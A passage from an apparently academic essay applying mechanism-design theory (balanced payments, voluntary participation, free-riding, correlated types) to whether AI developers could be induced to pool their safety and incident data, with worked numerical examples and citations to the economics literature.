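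There is little evidence on how much developers' safety data overlap, and it is mixed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes developers' logs as detailed about their own systems' failures but lacking breadth across the industry. If so, their data are closer to the separate data sets in the first example, but the proposal does not measure overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins, which suggests that at least some of their records overlap.

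The closest research on proprietary safety data is about self-driving cars. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines why companies withhold crash data and how to encourage them to share it, but not how much safer pooling would make their cars. For AI, the suggested projects in the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still include building incident data sets and designing incentives to share them.

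### When everyone should always contribute

If the costs of sharing are low enough, full contribution is efficient whatever the labs' types. In the overlapping example, this happens if every lab's cost is either 1 or 2. The decision is then always the same, so A's report has no effect on B and C. B and C each gain 5 from the pool and, if the two costs are equally likely, bear an average cost of 1.5, so A's expected externality is 7 whatever it reports. B's and C's expected externalities are also 7, so all the net transfers are zero.

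If one lab's data were much more valuable than the others', the transfers would not be zero, but they would still be fixed amounts that the labs could write into a contract at the start, so nobody would need to report a cost or agree on probabilities. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) points out that if one decision is best for every type, a scheme can always choose it and make no payments, which means that the scheme balances and nobody can gain by lying. The paper calls these cases "rather trivial" and excludes them from its proof that balanced payments cannot make honesty a dominant strategy for two participants.

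The 1979 mechanism is therefore unnecessary in the case that most favors full contribution. The labs would still need a contract that every lab is willing to sign and a way to detect signatories that hide some of their data, but payments based on reported costs provide neither.

*Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting where firms contribute all their data without any payments. A platform trains a model on the firms' combined data and gives every firm the best model it can. If no firm loses when the others' models improve, each does best by contributing everything, because holding data back would make its own model worse. A pool of safety records lacks this incentive, since a lab can read its own records whether or not it shares them. The paper also assumes that contributing data places no burden on a firm, whereas sharing safety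 data involves legal risk and redaction work.

The result changes in another case that Chen and colleagues analyze, where firms compete and an improvement in one firm's model can reduce its rivals' profits. If a better model is worth 4 to A but costs B 3 and C 2 in lost customers, giving it to A would lower the firms' total payoff by 1, so the efficient decision is to give A no model. A mechanism that maximized AI developers' total payoff could similarly keep safety data from a developer whose safer product would take business from the others.

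### Benefits outside the group

A's customers would have gained from its better model, but the firms' total doesn't include their gains or those of anyone else a safer model would protect. Suppose a data set is worth 3 to each of two other labs, costs its holder 7 to share, and would prevent accidents that cost the public 10. Society as a whole would gain 9 from sharing, but the three labs together would lose 1, so the 1979 mechanism would leave the data set out of the pool.

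Redesigning the payments can't fix this, because balanced payments only move money among the labs. Their combined loss from sharing remains 1, so at least one lab must end up worse off. Covering the loss requires money from outside the group, such as a public subsidy.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a gap of this kind in a model where one AI provider serves several competing firms. The provider and the firms can each pay for more safety training data, which makes costly accidents rarer according to a scaling law. The industry's profit is highest when the firms collect less data than would maximize market welfare, which also includes consumers' gains from the products. For three firms with moderately similar products and a scaling exponent of 1, the model's formulas imply that the firms must collect about 41% more data to maximize welfare than to maximize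 profit.

In the same model, competing firms collect more safety data than would maximize their joint profit, because part of a firm's reward for being safer is business taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. The provider, by contrast, may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because its safety data benefit every firm but the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for those benefits. Contributing to a pool is more like the provider's investment, because all the members benefit, so payments from the members could increase contributions.

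Tsoy also considers direct harm to consumers, which the measure of market welfare leaves out. Including this harm usually strengthens the case for safety data if more data can prevent most of it. Otherwise, it can weaken the case, because safer products are cheaper to supply and the resulting increase in sales can lead to more accidents. The model excludes catastrophic risks, where the benefits to outsiders could be largest.

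The gap between the labs' interests and the public's also depends on how much of the harm the labs pay for. If courts made the labs pay for half of the 10 in accident costs, sharing would save them 5 in damages and turn their combined loss of 1 into a gain of 4. Balanced payments could then finance sharing. But stricter liability might raise the cost of sharing above 7, because shared records can become evidence in court.

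## Why a developer may refuse to join

A −6 lab in the two-lab example expects to lose $2 million under the 1979 payments, so it will stay out if it has the choice. The 1979 theorem does not address this because it assumes that everyone takes part. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that someone who knows their own preferences, but not other people's, may expect to do worse in the mechanism than without a deal. How much this matters depends on when a lab can still leave and what it gets if it does.

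### Three chances to leave

The table gives a lab's payoff after the 1979 payments against each type of partner. (All amounts are again in millions of dollars.)

| Lab's net gain from pooling | Partner at +9 | Partner at +3 | Partner at −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| +3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| −6 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Before either lab knows its type, each expects 3, the average of the last column, and both would sign. Once the labs know their own types, a +9 or +3 lab still wants to take part, but a −6 lab doesn't, since its best possible result with any partner is zero. If the −6 lab could wait until it had seen both reports, it would most want to leave when its partner was at +9, because the pool would then go ahead and the −6 lab would lose 6 and receive only 1 in compensation.

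If −6 labs stay out and the others pool whenever they can, the average total gain falls from 6 to about 5.3. The labs miss only the deals between a +9 lab and a −6 lab. This drop may understate the loss for safety, because a lab is at −6 when its records are expensive to share, and records of serious failures are probably among the most expensive to share.

### Why better payments don't solve the problem

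Raising the payment to labs at −6 so that they join would lead other labs to claim to be at −6. It is easy to calculate the smallest payoffs that keep every type both honest and willing to join.

1. A −6 lab must expect at least 0, or it will stay out.
2. A −6 lab pools in one case out of three. A +3 lab that claimed −6 would receive the same payments and pool in the same case, but it would gain 3 from the pool where a real −6 lab loses 6. The lie would therefore leave it 9/3 = 3 better off than a −6 lab, so honesty must bring it at least 3.
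3. A +3 lab pools in two cases out of three. A +9 lab that claimed +3 would gain 6 more than a real +3 lab in each of them, or 4 on average. Honesty must therefore bring it at least 3 + 4 = 7.

These minimums average 10/3 per lab, or 20/3 for the two labs together. The best decisions produce a total gain of only 6, so the labs need outside money averaging at least 2/3 per decision. A balanced scheme brings in no outside money, so no balanced scheme can cover both labs' minimums.

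Even the minimum of 2/3 is optimistic, because it assumes only three types, which leaves the designer some freedom in setting the payments. If a lab's gain could also take any value between −6 and +9, however rarely, labs could misreport by small amounts and the designer would lose that freedom. The minimum would then rise to about 4, which is also the cost of adding a flat 2 to each lab's 1979 payment. Real costs of sharing can take almost any value, so 4 is probably the better guide.

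The size of the worst loss also matters. If the most reluctant type lost 1 from pooling rather than 6, the minimum payoffs would add up to exactly the expected gain, and balanced payments would be just enough for all three types to join.

Labs without a sponsor can still do fairly well. They could skip the payments and pool only when both want to, which gives the average gain of 5.3 above. With three types, they could raise the average gain to nearly 5.9 by using balanced payments and a lottery that lets a +9 lab and a −6 lab pool four times out of five. Two labs lose little by allowing refusals, but they can't guarantee the best decision every time.

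### The general theorems

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the best-known result of this kind for a buyer and a seller of a single object. In the case of safety data, the object could be one lab's record, and the seller's value for it would be the cost of sharing. The theorem assumes that:

- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range;
- the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale is worthwhile;
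- both sides care only about their average gain in money;
- each side knows its own value when it decides whether to take part.

Under these assumptions, no scheme without outside money can make both sides willing to take part and produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that would work averages 1/6. The expected gain from trade is also 1/6, so a sponsor would have to spend, on average, as much as the trade is worth. Without a subsidy, the best rule is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, which achieves about 84% of the possible gain. The two sides can do this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher.

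Economists still treat the theorem as a basic limit on bargaining. Figueroa (2026) starts from it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* when discussing deals over several assets at once. These assets include patents that overlap or complement each other, as safety data might.

The theorem may not apply if one of its assumptions fails. If the buyer always gains more from sharing than the seller loses, the ranges don't overlap and a fixed price between them works. The theorem can also fail when there are only a few types. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and selling at a price of 2 whenever both agree is efficient. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.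 This probably doesn't help with safety data, because the leading developers are large companies with little reason to worry about risking a few million dollars.

Adding participants generally makes agreement harder to reach. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. If types are independent, then under mild conditions the probability that the group reaches an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. In a large group, one member's report hardly affects the decision, so members are tempted to understate their gains to pay less.

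The difficulty can be severe in small groups too. Kosenok and Severinov (2002) describe, in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, four people deciding whether to build something that is worthwhile only if at least three of them value it highly. Suppose a high value is 10, a low value is 2, the two are equally likely and the cost is 31. A person with a high value who claimed a low one would still get the project if the other three had high values, which happens one time in eight, and would pay at most 2 for something worth 10. Each high-value person must therefore gain at least 1 on average from reporting truthfully. Since two of the four have high values on average, the group needs an average gain of at least 2, but the project creates only about 0.8.

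Two further results are more hopeful. Kosenok and Severinov prove that if types are statistically related rather than independent, groups of three or more can almost always combine efficiency, balance and voluntary participation. Grüner, in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, observes that in the impossibility theorems, anyone who refuses can block the project for good. If a refusal leads instead to a majority vote with equal cost shares, there may be an efficient scheme that everyone prefers to the vote.

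The two-lab example can illustrate Grüner's idea. Suppose that if either lab refuses the scheme, a rule makes both pool their data without payments. A lab that refuses then gets its full value from pooling, which is +9, +3 or −6. Now let each lab that reports −6 pay the other 1, and each lab that reports +3 receive 1 from the other. The labs pool when their reports add up to more than zero, as before. Honest labs expect 9, 3 and −3 respectively, so no lab does better by refusing, and no lab gains by lying. In effect, a −6 lab pays 1 for the chance to stop a pool that would do more harm than good.

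The right to refuse is a kind of property right, and its terms can determine whether a deal is possible. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, finds that the success of voluntary bargaining over public goods depends closely on how such rights are arranged. At present, each AI developer owns its records outright and can keep them private if talks fail, which favors refusal.

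### Taking the data without joining

In the two-lab example, a lab that refuses gets nothing from the other. With three or more labs, the others may pool their data without it, and it may still benefit from that data.

Sharing costs each of the three labs with overlapping data sets either 1 or 2 in the case where all three should always contribute. Each lab then gets data worth 4 + 1 = 5 and ends up at least 3 better off than with no pool. But if A stays out while B and C pool, and A can still read what they share, A gets the same 5 at no cost.

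A will therefore join only if its payment at least covers its cost. Its report doesn't affect the decision, so a lab with a cost of 1 must expect at least as large a payment as a lab with a cost of 2, or it would claim the higher cost. Each lab must therefore expect at least 2. These payments would total at least 6, but balanced payments add up to zero, so they can't get all three labs to join, even though full contribution would bring the labs a combined net gain of at least 9.

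Free-riding on data is easier than free-riding on many other public goods. Healy studies schemes in which anyone can withhold a payment, and the group then provides only as much of the good as the remaining payments can fund, so someone who refuses to pay for a park may get a smaller one. But a lab that withholds its records still has them, so its refusal doesn't reduce the data available to it.

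The same reasoning gives a general condition for pools in which full contribution is always efficient. For each type that a lab might have, take its payoff from the full pool, before any transfer, and subtract what it would expect from staying out. Call the lowest of these differences *w*, the lab's worst-case gain from joining. Balanced payments can keep every lab in the pool exactly when

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≥ 0.

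A lab must expect the same transfer whatever it reports, so the transfer has to be large enough for its most reluctant type, which for lab *i* means at least −wᵢ. If the *w*'s sum to less than zero, these minimum transfers sum to more than zero and the labs can't fund them, so the condition is necessary. If the *w*'s sum to zero or more, each lab can receive a fixed payment of −wᵢ plus an equal share of the surplus.

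| What happens if one lab refuses | Its payoff outside | Worst-case gain from joining | Sum for three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other two pool, and it can read their data | 5 | (5 − 2) − 5 = −2 | −6 |
| The other two pool, and they deny it access | 0 | (5 − 2) − 0 = 3 | 9 |
| The whole pool is off | 0 | (5 − 2) − 0 = 3 | 9 |

In the last two rows, the labs would join without any payments. Payments become useful when the labs differ. Suppose A's data are worth 5 to each of the others, while B's and C's data are worth only 1 to each lab that lacks them. Sharing costs A up to 4 and the others up to 1. If a lab that stays out gets no access, the worst-case gain from joining is 2 − 4 = −2 for A and 6 − 1 = 5 each for B and C. These gains sum to 8, so payments can make all three willing to join. For example, if B and C each pay 2 to A, A gains at least 2 and they gain at least 3 each. But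 if a lab that stays out can read everything, the worst-case gains are −4, −1 and −1, and no balanced payments will work.

The condition is stricter if the best decision depends on the labs' types, because labs must also have a reason to report their types honestly. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1997) considers a version of the Clarke payments that charges each participant the most that its most reluctant type will accept. An efficient, balanced and voluntary scheme exists if and only if these payments would leave the organizer with money on average. The result assumes independent types that vary continuously, but lets the payoff from refusing depend on a participant's type and on what the others do without it.

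Segal and Whinston explain in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that when the condition holds, adding fixed sums to the 1979 payments is enough to make everyone willing to join. In the two-lab example, each lab's most reluctant type expects −2 under those payments. Moving a fixed sum from one lab to the other leaves the total shortfall at 4, because one lab loses what the other gains.

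### Evidence from models of computer security

Firms on a shared network are a close parallel. One firm's spending on computer security protects the others, because attackers can't use its machines against them, and it can't exclude them from that protection. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, study whether taxes and rewards can bring about the best level of spending. To determine whether a firm would join, they compare what it gets in the scheme with what it would get if it alone left and the others kept cooperating, rather than with what it would get if there were no scheme. The firm that leaves chooses its own spending, and the remaining firms do what is best for themselves as a group.

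They prove that no system of taxes and rewards can achieve the best spending, keep participation voluntary and avoid outside subsidies all at once in every network. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem depends on private information, but in this model everyone knows everyone else's costs and risks, so free-riding is enough to produce the impossibility.

In one of their counterexamples, a central firm's spending protects all the others, while each outer firm's spending protects only itself and the center. The best plan is for the center to do all the spending. An outer firm that leaves still enjoys nearly all the protection, so it won't pay much to stay. If risk falls exponentially with spending, their formulas imply that the most an organizer can collect without driving anyone out is *c*(1 − ln *N*), where *c* is the cost of a unit of security and *N* is the number of firms.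 This is negative for three or more firms. With six firms, the organizer would need a subsidy of about 0.8*c*.

Naghizadeh and Liu also find cases where voluntary participation and a balanced budget are compatible. In one set of simulations, eight of ten firms depend mostly on their own security and two mostly on that of others. The eight will join only if they would have to keep spending on security after leaving. By analogy, an AI developer has more reason to join a data pool if it would otherwise have to run the same evaluations and find the same faults at its own expense.

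In several of the cases studied, the incentive to stay out is strongest where cooperation would do the most good. When firms affect one another less, they spend closer to the right amount anyway, and small payments are enough to keep them in. If AI developers could learn a lot from one another's failures, the pool would be valuable, but so would access to it without joining.

### Denying access to outsiders

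Labs could deal with free-riding by agreeing that one refusal cancels the whole pool, but the threat may not be believable. In the overlapping example, if A refuses, B and C each still gain at least 4 − 2 = 2 from pooling with each other. They would be tempted to pool anyway, and if A expects that, the threat won't persuade it to join. A threat to deny A access is more credible because B and C lose nothing by keeping their records from A.

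*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) includes access to databases among its examples of public goods from which users can be excluded. Large groups that must rely on voluntary agreement can almost never provide a costly public good that everyone can use, but they often can if they are able to exclude people. A fixed fee for access then works nearly as well as any more complex scheme, balances the budget and makes honesty a dominant strategy. Norman's result is for large groups with independent types, so it is only suggestive for six companies.

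A pool of safety data could not exclude outsiders completely. Engineers change jobs, companies publish research, and a rival can sometimes infer a fix from how a new model behaves. In the overlapping example, a lab with a cost of 2 gains 3 by joining, so it will still join without payment as long as staying out brings it no more than 3 of the 5 that the data are worth. The pool can therefore leak up to 60% of its value before it needs payments. Beyond that point, balanced payments couldn't keep the pool together, because all three labs would need to receive them. Lawyers' time and legal risk could raise the cost of sharing and lower that threshold.

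The Frontier Model Forum's members-only exchange already excludes outsiders to some extent. The Forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, which would make the data useful to more developers but weaken the incentive to join unless non-members had to contribute something in return.

Excluding a developer from the records may also lead it to release a less safe model, a harm the labs may not take into account. The threat of exclusion does no harm if it persuades everyone to join. If a developer still refuses, the members have to choose between sharing a warning with it anyway, which encourages others to leave, and withholding a warning that could prevent an accident.

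### Compulsion and early commitment

A government could remove the right to refuse. The 1979 payments would then lead to the best decisions, but a lab with a value of −6 would lose 2 on average, and would lose 5 when its partner's value was +9. A government with this power might prefer to require developers to report their incidents.

In *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, Bierbrauer (2009) asks when people would agree in advance to compulsory participation. In his model, they choose the rules before they know how much they will value a public good. If the organizer acts in their interest, they unanimously accept that they will sometimes have to pay for things they don't want, because they gain on average. If the organizer keeps most of the benefits, they prefer a right to refuse, even though it leads to worse decisions. Balanced payments leave no surplus for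 an organizer to keep, which favors binding rules for a data pool. A small developer might still want a right to leave if it expected the largest members to write the rules in their own favor.

Developers could also bind themselves by signing a contract before they know their types. Both labs in the two-lab example would sign, since each expects 3. The contract would then have to hold even if one discovered that it was at −6. If labs had to decide whether to leave before seeing each other's reports, a deposit of more than 2, which a lab forfeits by leaving, would be enough to keep them in. If they could leave after seeing the reports, the deposit would have to be more than 5.

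But existing developers have years of incident records. They know which would embarrass them, and their lawyers probably know roughly which could lead to a lawsuit. The early stage has passed for these records. A company that knows it is at −6 will refuse a contract that covers only its old records.

A lab that expects to lose by joining this year might still sign a contract that also covers future records. Suppose the labs make a new decision every year and draw new types each time. A lab at −6 in the first year expects to lose 2 that year and gain 3 in each later year, so even a two-year contract is worth signing. But if a −6 lab always stays at −6, it expects to lose 2 every year, and no contract length makes joining worthwhile.

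Real developers are probably somewhere in between. Each new model brings failures that nobody could have listed in advance, which favors early signing, but a company's legal exposure and its attitude to secrecy change more slowly. Some uncertainty is enough to make a developer willing to sign. For example, a lab might privately suspect it will be at −6, and think that +9 and +3 are equally likely otherwise. It expects −2 in the bad case and an average of 5.5 in the others, so it will sign if it puts the chance of being at −6 below about 73%.

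Developers could also agree to pool only what they record after signing. The contract would be easier to accept and could start at once, but older records would stay private. Some of these will become less damaging to share as companies fix the faults and retire the models, and members could offer a fixed price for them. Developers are most likely to withhold the records that could still lead to a lawsuit, and they already know which ones those are.

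## Independent types and the failures that developers have in common

The 1979 payments also rely on the assumption that a lab can infer nothing about other labs' types from its own. In the two-lab example, a lab thinks its partner is equally likely to be at +9, +3 or −6, whatever its own type. But real developers train similar models by similar methods, so a developer that finds a serious fault in its model has reason to suspect that its competitors' models have the same fault.

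### The independence condition

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet write pᵢ(· | αᵢ) for the probabilities that participant *i* gives to the others' types when its own type is αᵢ. The independence condition requires these probabilities to be the same whatever type *i* has:

pᵢ(· | αᵢ) = pᵢ(· | αᵢ′) for every pair of types αᵢ and αᵢ′.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the independence condition "very restrictive" because it makes every participant's beliefs common knowledge. In their model, everyone knows how a lab's beliefs depend on its type, so if the beliefs don't vary with type, everyone knows what the lab believes. An organizer can then calculate the lab's expected externality using the same forecast the lab would use.

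Publicly known events need not violate the independence condition. If a court ruling makes shared records easier to obtain, every lab's cost of sharing rises, but all the labs can see this and revise their probabilities. Their types may still be independent given the ruling. The difficulty comes from private knowledge that tends to coincide, for example when two labs have each found the same fault and told nobody.

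### How correlation breaks the payments

Suppose a lab's partner has the same type as the lab with probability 0.6, and each of the other two types with probability 0.2. The three types are still equally likely overall, so an organizer who ignored the correlation would keep paying expected externalities of 2, 4 and 3 for reports of +9, +3 and −6. All amounts are in millions of dollars. The table gives a lab's expected gain from pooling plus this payment. It leaves out the lab's payment towards its partner's externality, which its own report cannot change.

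| True net gain | Reports +9 | Reports +3 | Reports −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 11.0 | **11.2** | 8.4 |
| +3 | 5.0 | **6.4** | 3.6 |
| −6 | −4.0 | 1.6 | **1.8** |

A +9 lab now does better by claiming +3. The lie raises its payment by 2 but prevents it from pooling with a −6 partner. When a third of its partners were at −6, it lost an average of 9/3 = 3 by not pooling with them, which outweighed the higher payment. Now only a fifth are at −6, so it loses an average of 9/5 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gains.

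The loss is modest in this case. If every +9 lab claims +3, the labs miss the deals between a +9 lab and a −6 lab, and their average total gain falls from 6.8 to 6.4. The original payments would have kept every lab honest as long as the probability of matching types stayed below about 56%. They can tolerate that much correlation because there are only three types. If a lab's gain could take any value, even slight correlation would generally tempt labs to misreport a little.

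The obvious fix is to calculate each payment from the beliefs of the type the lab reports. A lab that reports +9 would receive 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8, one that reports +3 would receive 3.6, and one that reports −6 would receive 1.8.

This makes the problem worse. An honest +3 lab expects 2.4 from pooling and 3.6 from the payment, or 6.0 in total. If it claims +9, it expects 3 from pooling and 4.8 from the payment, or 7.8. The organizer pays it as if its partner were probably at +9, but the lab knows its partner is probably at +3 and would gain only 2.4 on average. A −6 lab now gains by lying too, because claiming +3 brings it 1.2 rather than 0.6. Each lab's report now affects the forecast as well as the decision, so a lab can profit by pretending to be optimistic about its partner.

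### Balanced payments that still work

Other balanced payments do keep the labs honest. Suppose the labs use only one of the 1979 payments, the 2 that a +9 lab pays to a +3 partner. If the two labs have a 60% chance of being the same type, a +9 lab expects 8.6 if it is honest and 8.4 if it claims +3. A +3 lab expects 2.8 if it is honest and 1.8 if it claims +9. A −6 lab expects −1.2 if it is honest and −2.0 if it claims +3. The remaining lies are worse still, so honesty is best for every type, although the −6 lab would still rather not join.

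Theorem 7 of the 1979 paper shows that if each participant has finitely many types and the participants' beliefs satisfy a "compatibility condition", some balanced payment scheme makes honesty an equilibrium and always leads to the best decision. Independence is one way to meet the condition. The theorem gives no formula for the payments, but its proof reduces finding them to solving a list of linear inequalities, which a computer could do.

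The original compatibility condition is hard to interpret, but *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) gives a clearer and slightly more general version. It requires that the participants be able to raise any sum among themselves, even one that varies with their reports, without giving anyone a reason to lie. If they can, they can start with Groves payments and add a second set that cancels the surplus or deficit. The paper proves that this version holds exactly when a designer can balance every scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium.

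One unusual participant is enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose lab C builds its models so differently that its type tells it nothing about the types of A and B. C can then cover any deficit left by the Groves payments, or keep any surplus. In return, A and B pay C the average deficit, or receive the average surplus from it, as calculated from C's report. C expects to break even on this exchange whatever it reports, and A and B cannot influence what they pay or receive in it. The budget therefore balances even if A and B have closely related types.

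The number of labs matters. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982), in *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs*, show that for two participants whose beliefs come from a common set of probabilities, the condition holds exactly when their types are independent. Two labs with correlated types can therefore never satisfy it. They may still find payments that suit their particular costs and benefits, as the repaired example shows, but such payments are not guaranteed to exist.

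D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (1990), in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, work out when two participants fail:

- If each participant has only two types, correlation does no harm, because balanced payments can make honesty best whatever anyone believes.
- If they have more types, there are cases in which no balanced scheme works. The paper constructs one in which each participant is almost certain of the other's preferences. The 1979 payments get their flexibility from averaging over what a participant doesn't know about the others, and here there is almost nothing left to average over. The failure survives small changes in the beliefs, so it isn't a freak result.
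- If there are three or more participants with finitely many types, a balanced scheme exists for nearly all beliefs.

The word "nearly" is necessary because *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) constructs a case with three participants, each with four types, in which no balanced scheme leads to the best decisions. Such cases, the paper adds, are very hard to find. On this evidence, correlation is a serious theoretical obstacle for two labs but a much smaller one for the Frontier Model Forum's six members.

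The 1982 paper proves that two labs that can't balance their payments exactly can still balance them on average, provided the set of types is finite and the labs agree on the probabilities. The labs could use Clarke payments and let an insurer keep the proceeds. If their types match with 60% probability, those payments would average 1.2 in total, so the insurer could pay each lab 0.6 in advance and expect to break even. The insurer would lose money if it had misjudged the correlation, but the labs would still have no reason to lie.

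### Bets on the other labs' reports

Correlation between labs' types can even help, because a lab that lies about its own type also misrepresents what it expects the others' types to be. An organizer can make the lab bet on those expectations.

Suppose there are three labs, and any two have the same type with probability 0.6. A and B bet on C's report. If only one of their reports matches C's, the lab whose report doesn't match pays the other 1. A matches C with probability 0.6 if it is honest but 0.2 if it lies, so lying costs it 0.4 on average. A has a similar bet with C about B, so lying costs it 0.8 in total. The payments always sum to zero, and multiplying the stakes multiplies the cost of lying. The 2003 paper uses a more general version, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, that works for nearly all patterns of correlation. It requires at least three labs because each pair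 needs a third lab to bet on.

If the stakes are high enough, the organizer can get honest reports under any decision rule, even one that goes against the labs' interests. A government could therefore choose a rule that takes into account how safer models benefit the public, provided it could make the labs take part. Comparing reports in this way might also help detect false data.

Cremer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) is the best-known use of this idea. It considers a seller whose bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't. By making payments depend on this knowledge, the seller can often earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

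An outside organizer could do the same to the two labs by offering each a bet that pays 2 if its partner's report matches its own and costs 3 if not. An honest lab expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and a liar expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2. If the organizer raises the stakes to 6.6 and 9.9, neither lab gains by lying. The organizer can then charge each type exactly what it expects to gain from pooling, which is 9, 2.4 or −1.2, and collect the whole average surplus of 6.8.

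An organizer that wanted to help the labs could return the money by paying each lab 3.4. Every type would then expect 3.4, so even the −6 lab would be willing to join. Correlation can remove the participation problem, though here the payments balance only on average. Kosenok and Severinov's result, which also depends on related types, achieves exact balance for three or more participants.

### Why developers might not accept such bets

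The stakes can be very large. In the example, a −6 lab with a +9 partner would lose 6 from pooling and 9.9 on the bet, for a net loss of 11.3 after the organizer's payments of 1.2 and 3.4. Weaker correlation requires higher stakes, because an honest lab's forecast then differs less from a liar's. If types matched 34% of the time and each other combination had a 33% chance, the bet would have to pay about 333 for a match and cost about 171 otherwise, while the pool would be worth about 6 on average.

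A lab that lost such a bet might be unable or unwilling to pay. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if participants have limited liability or dislike risk. The largest developers could afford to lose $11 million, but a bet of $171 million over one set of incident records would be hard to justify to any board.

High stakes also turn small errors in the assumed probabilities into large losses. If the organizer assumed a 34% chance of a match and the true figure was 30%, an honest lab would lose about 20 on average from the larger bet, more than three times the value of the pool. Nobody has measured such probabilities for AI developers to within a few percentage points.

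The simpler payments in the repaired example are less sensitive to the correlation. The payment of 2 from a +9 lab to a +3 lab keeps both honest if the chance of a match is at most about 64%. A payment of 1.5 works if the chance is between 33% and 71%. The organizer would need only a rough idea of the correlation, at least when there are so few types.

A more basic objection is that the bets work only if a lab's beliefs reveal its costs and benefits. Two labs could expect exactly the same failures at their competitors but face very different legal risks. Both would bet the same way on the competitors' reports, so the bets couldn't separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that the usual optimism about extraction depends on which beliefs a model allows. If it allows all mixtures of the beliefs under consideration,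 and some of those beliefs don't determine a participant's preferences, full extraction typically fails.

### A shock that affects every lab

Correlation often has a common cause. For example, a new kind of attack might work on most models, with each lab learning of it only through its own incidents. Hellwig (2021) studies this pattern in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, for a public good that a group either builds or doesn't. An unobserved shock affects how much everyone values the good, but given the shock, each person's value is independent of the others'.

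Hellwig argues that a generalized version of the 1979 mechanism gives the best decision with a balanced budget. This version calculates the 1979 payments for each possible shock and then averages them, weighting each shock by its probability before anyone knows their own type.

This argument seems to have a gap. With two labs, averaging in this way gives the same payments as ignoring correlation (2, 4 and 3 in the example), and those fail when types match 60% of the time. A lab can infer something about the shock from its own type, so it doesn't use the same weights as the organizer. The averaged payments therefore don't establish the result, though it may still be right for larger groups, since balanced payments of some kind exist for nearly all beliefs when there are three or more participants with finitely many types.

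If the labs could discover the shock before reporting, the difficulty would disappear. For example, they might first run the same public test on all their models and publish the results. Their remaining private information might then be close to independent, and the ordinary 1979 payments would work.

Hellwig's second main result concerns schemes that keep people honest whatever the probabilities of the shock and of each person's values, so that the designer needn't know them. For three or more people, no such scheme can treat everyone alike, always make the best decision and balance its budget all at once.

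A case with three people and a good that costs 12 shows why. Each person values the good at 0, 2 or 11, and the best rule is to build it if their values add up to more than 12.

1. Suppose everyone is almost sure that the other two value the good at 11. The group will build it whatever one person reports, so that person's charge can't depend on the report. When all three report 11, they pay 4 each, so anyone facing two reports of 11 must pay 4, even if they report 0.
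2. Now suppose everyone is almost sure that the others value it at 0. The case that matters is then one in which the others report 0 and 11. Somebody who values the good at 2 can report 0 and pay nothing, so a report of 2 can't cost more than 2. Somebody who values it at 11 could report 2 and still get the good, so a report of 11 can't cost more than 2 either.
3. If the actual values are 0, 11 and 11, the first person pays 4 and the others pay at most 2 each. That raises no more than 8, which doesn't cover the cost of 12.

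A scheme designed for one set of probabilities avoids the conflict because it has to work for only one set of beliefs. Hellwig also shows that the surplus from Clarke payments tends to vanish in very large groups even when their members face a shared shock.

### Evidence that AI models fail together

Research mostly finds that different developers' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, comparing 349 models on one set of test questions and 71 on another. It also compares the errors of 20 models in assessing résumés. The agreement is substantial, and higher for models with shared characteristics and for more accurate models.

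Some of this is easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one was built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8% of the time, on about 22% of all the questions, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. The finding about accuracy matters most for a data pool, because the developers that would join it make some of the most accurate models.

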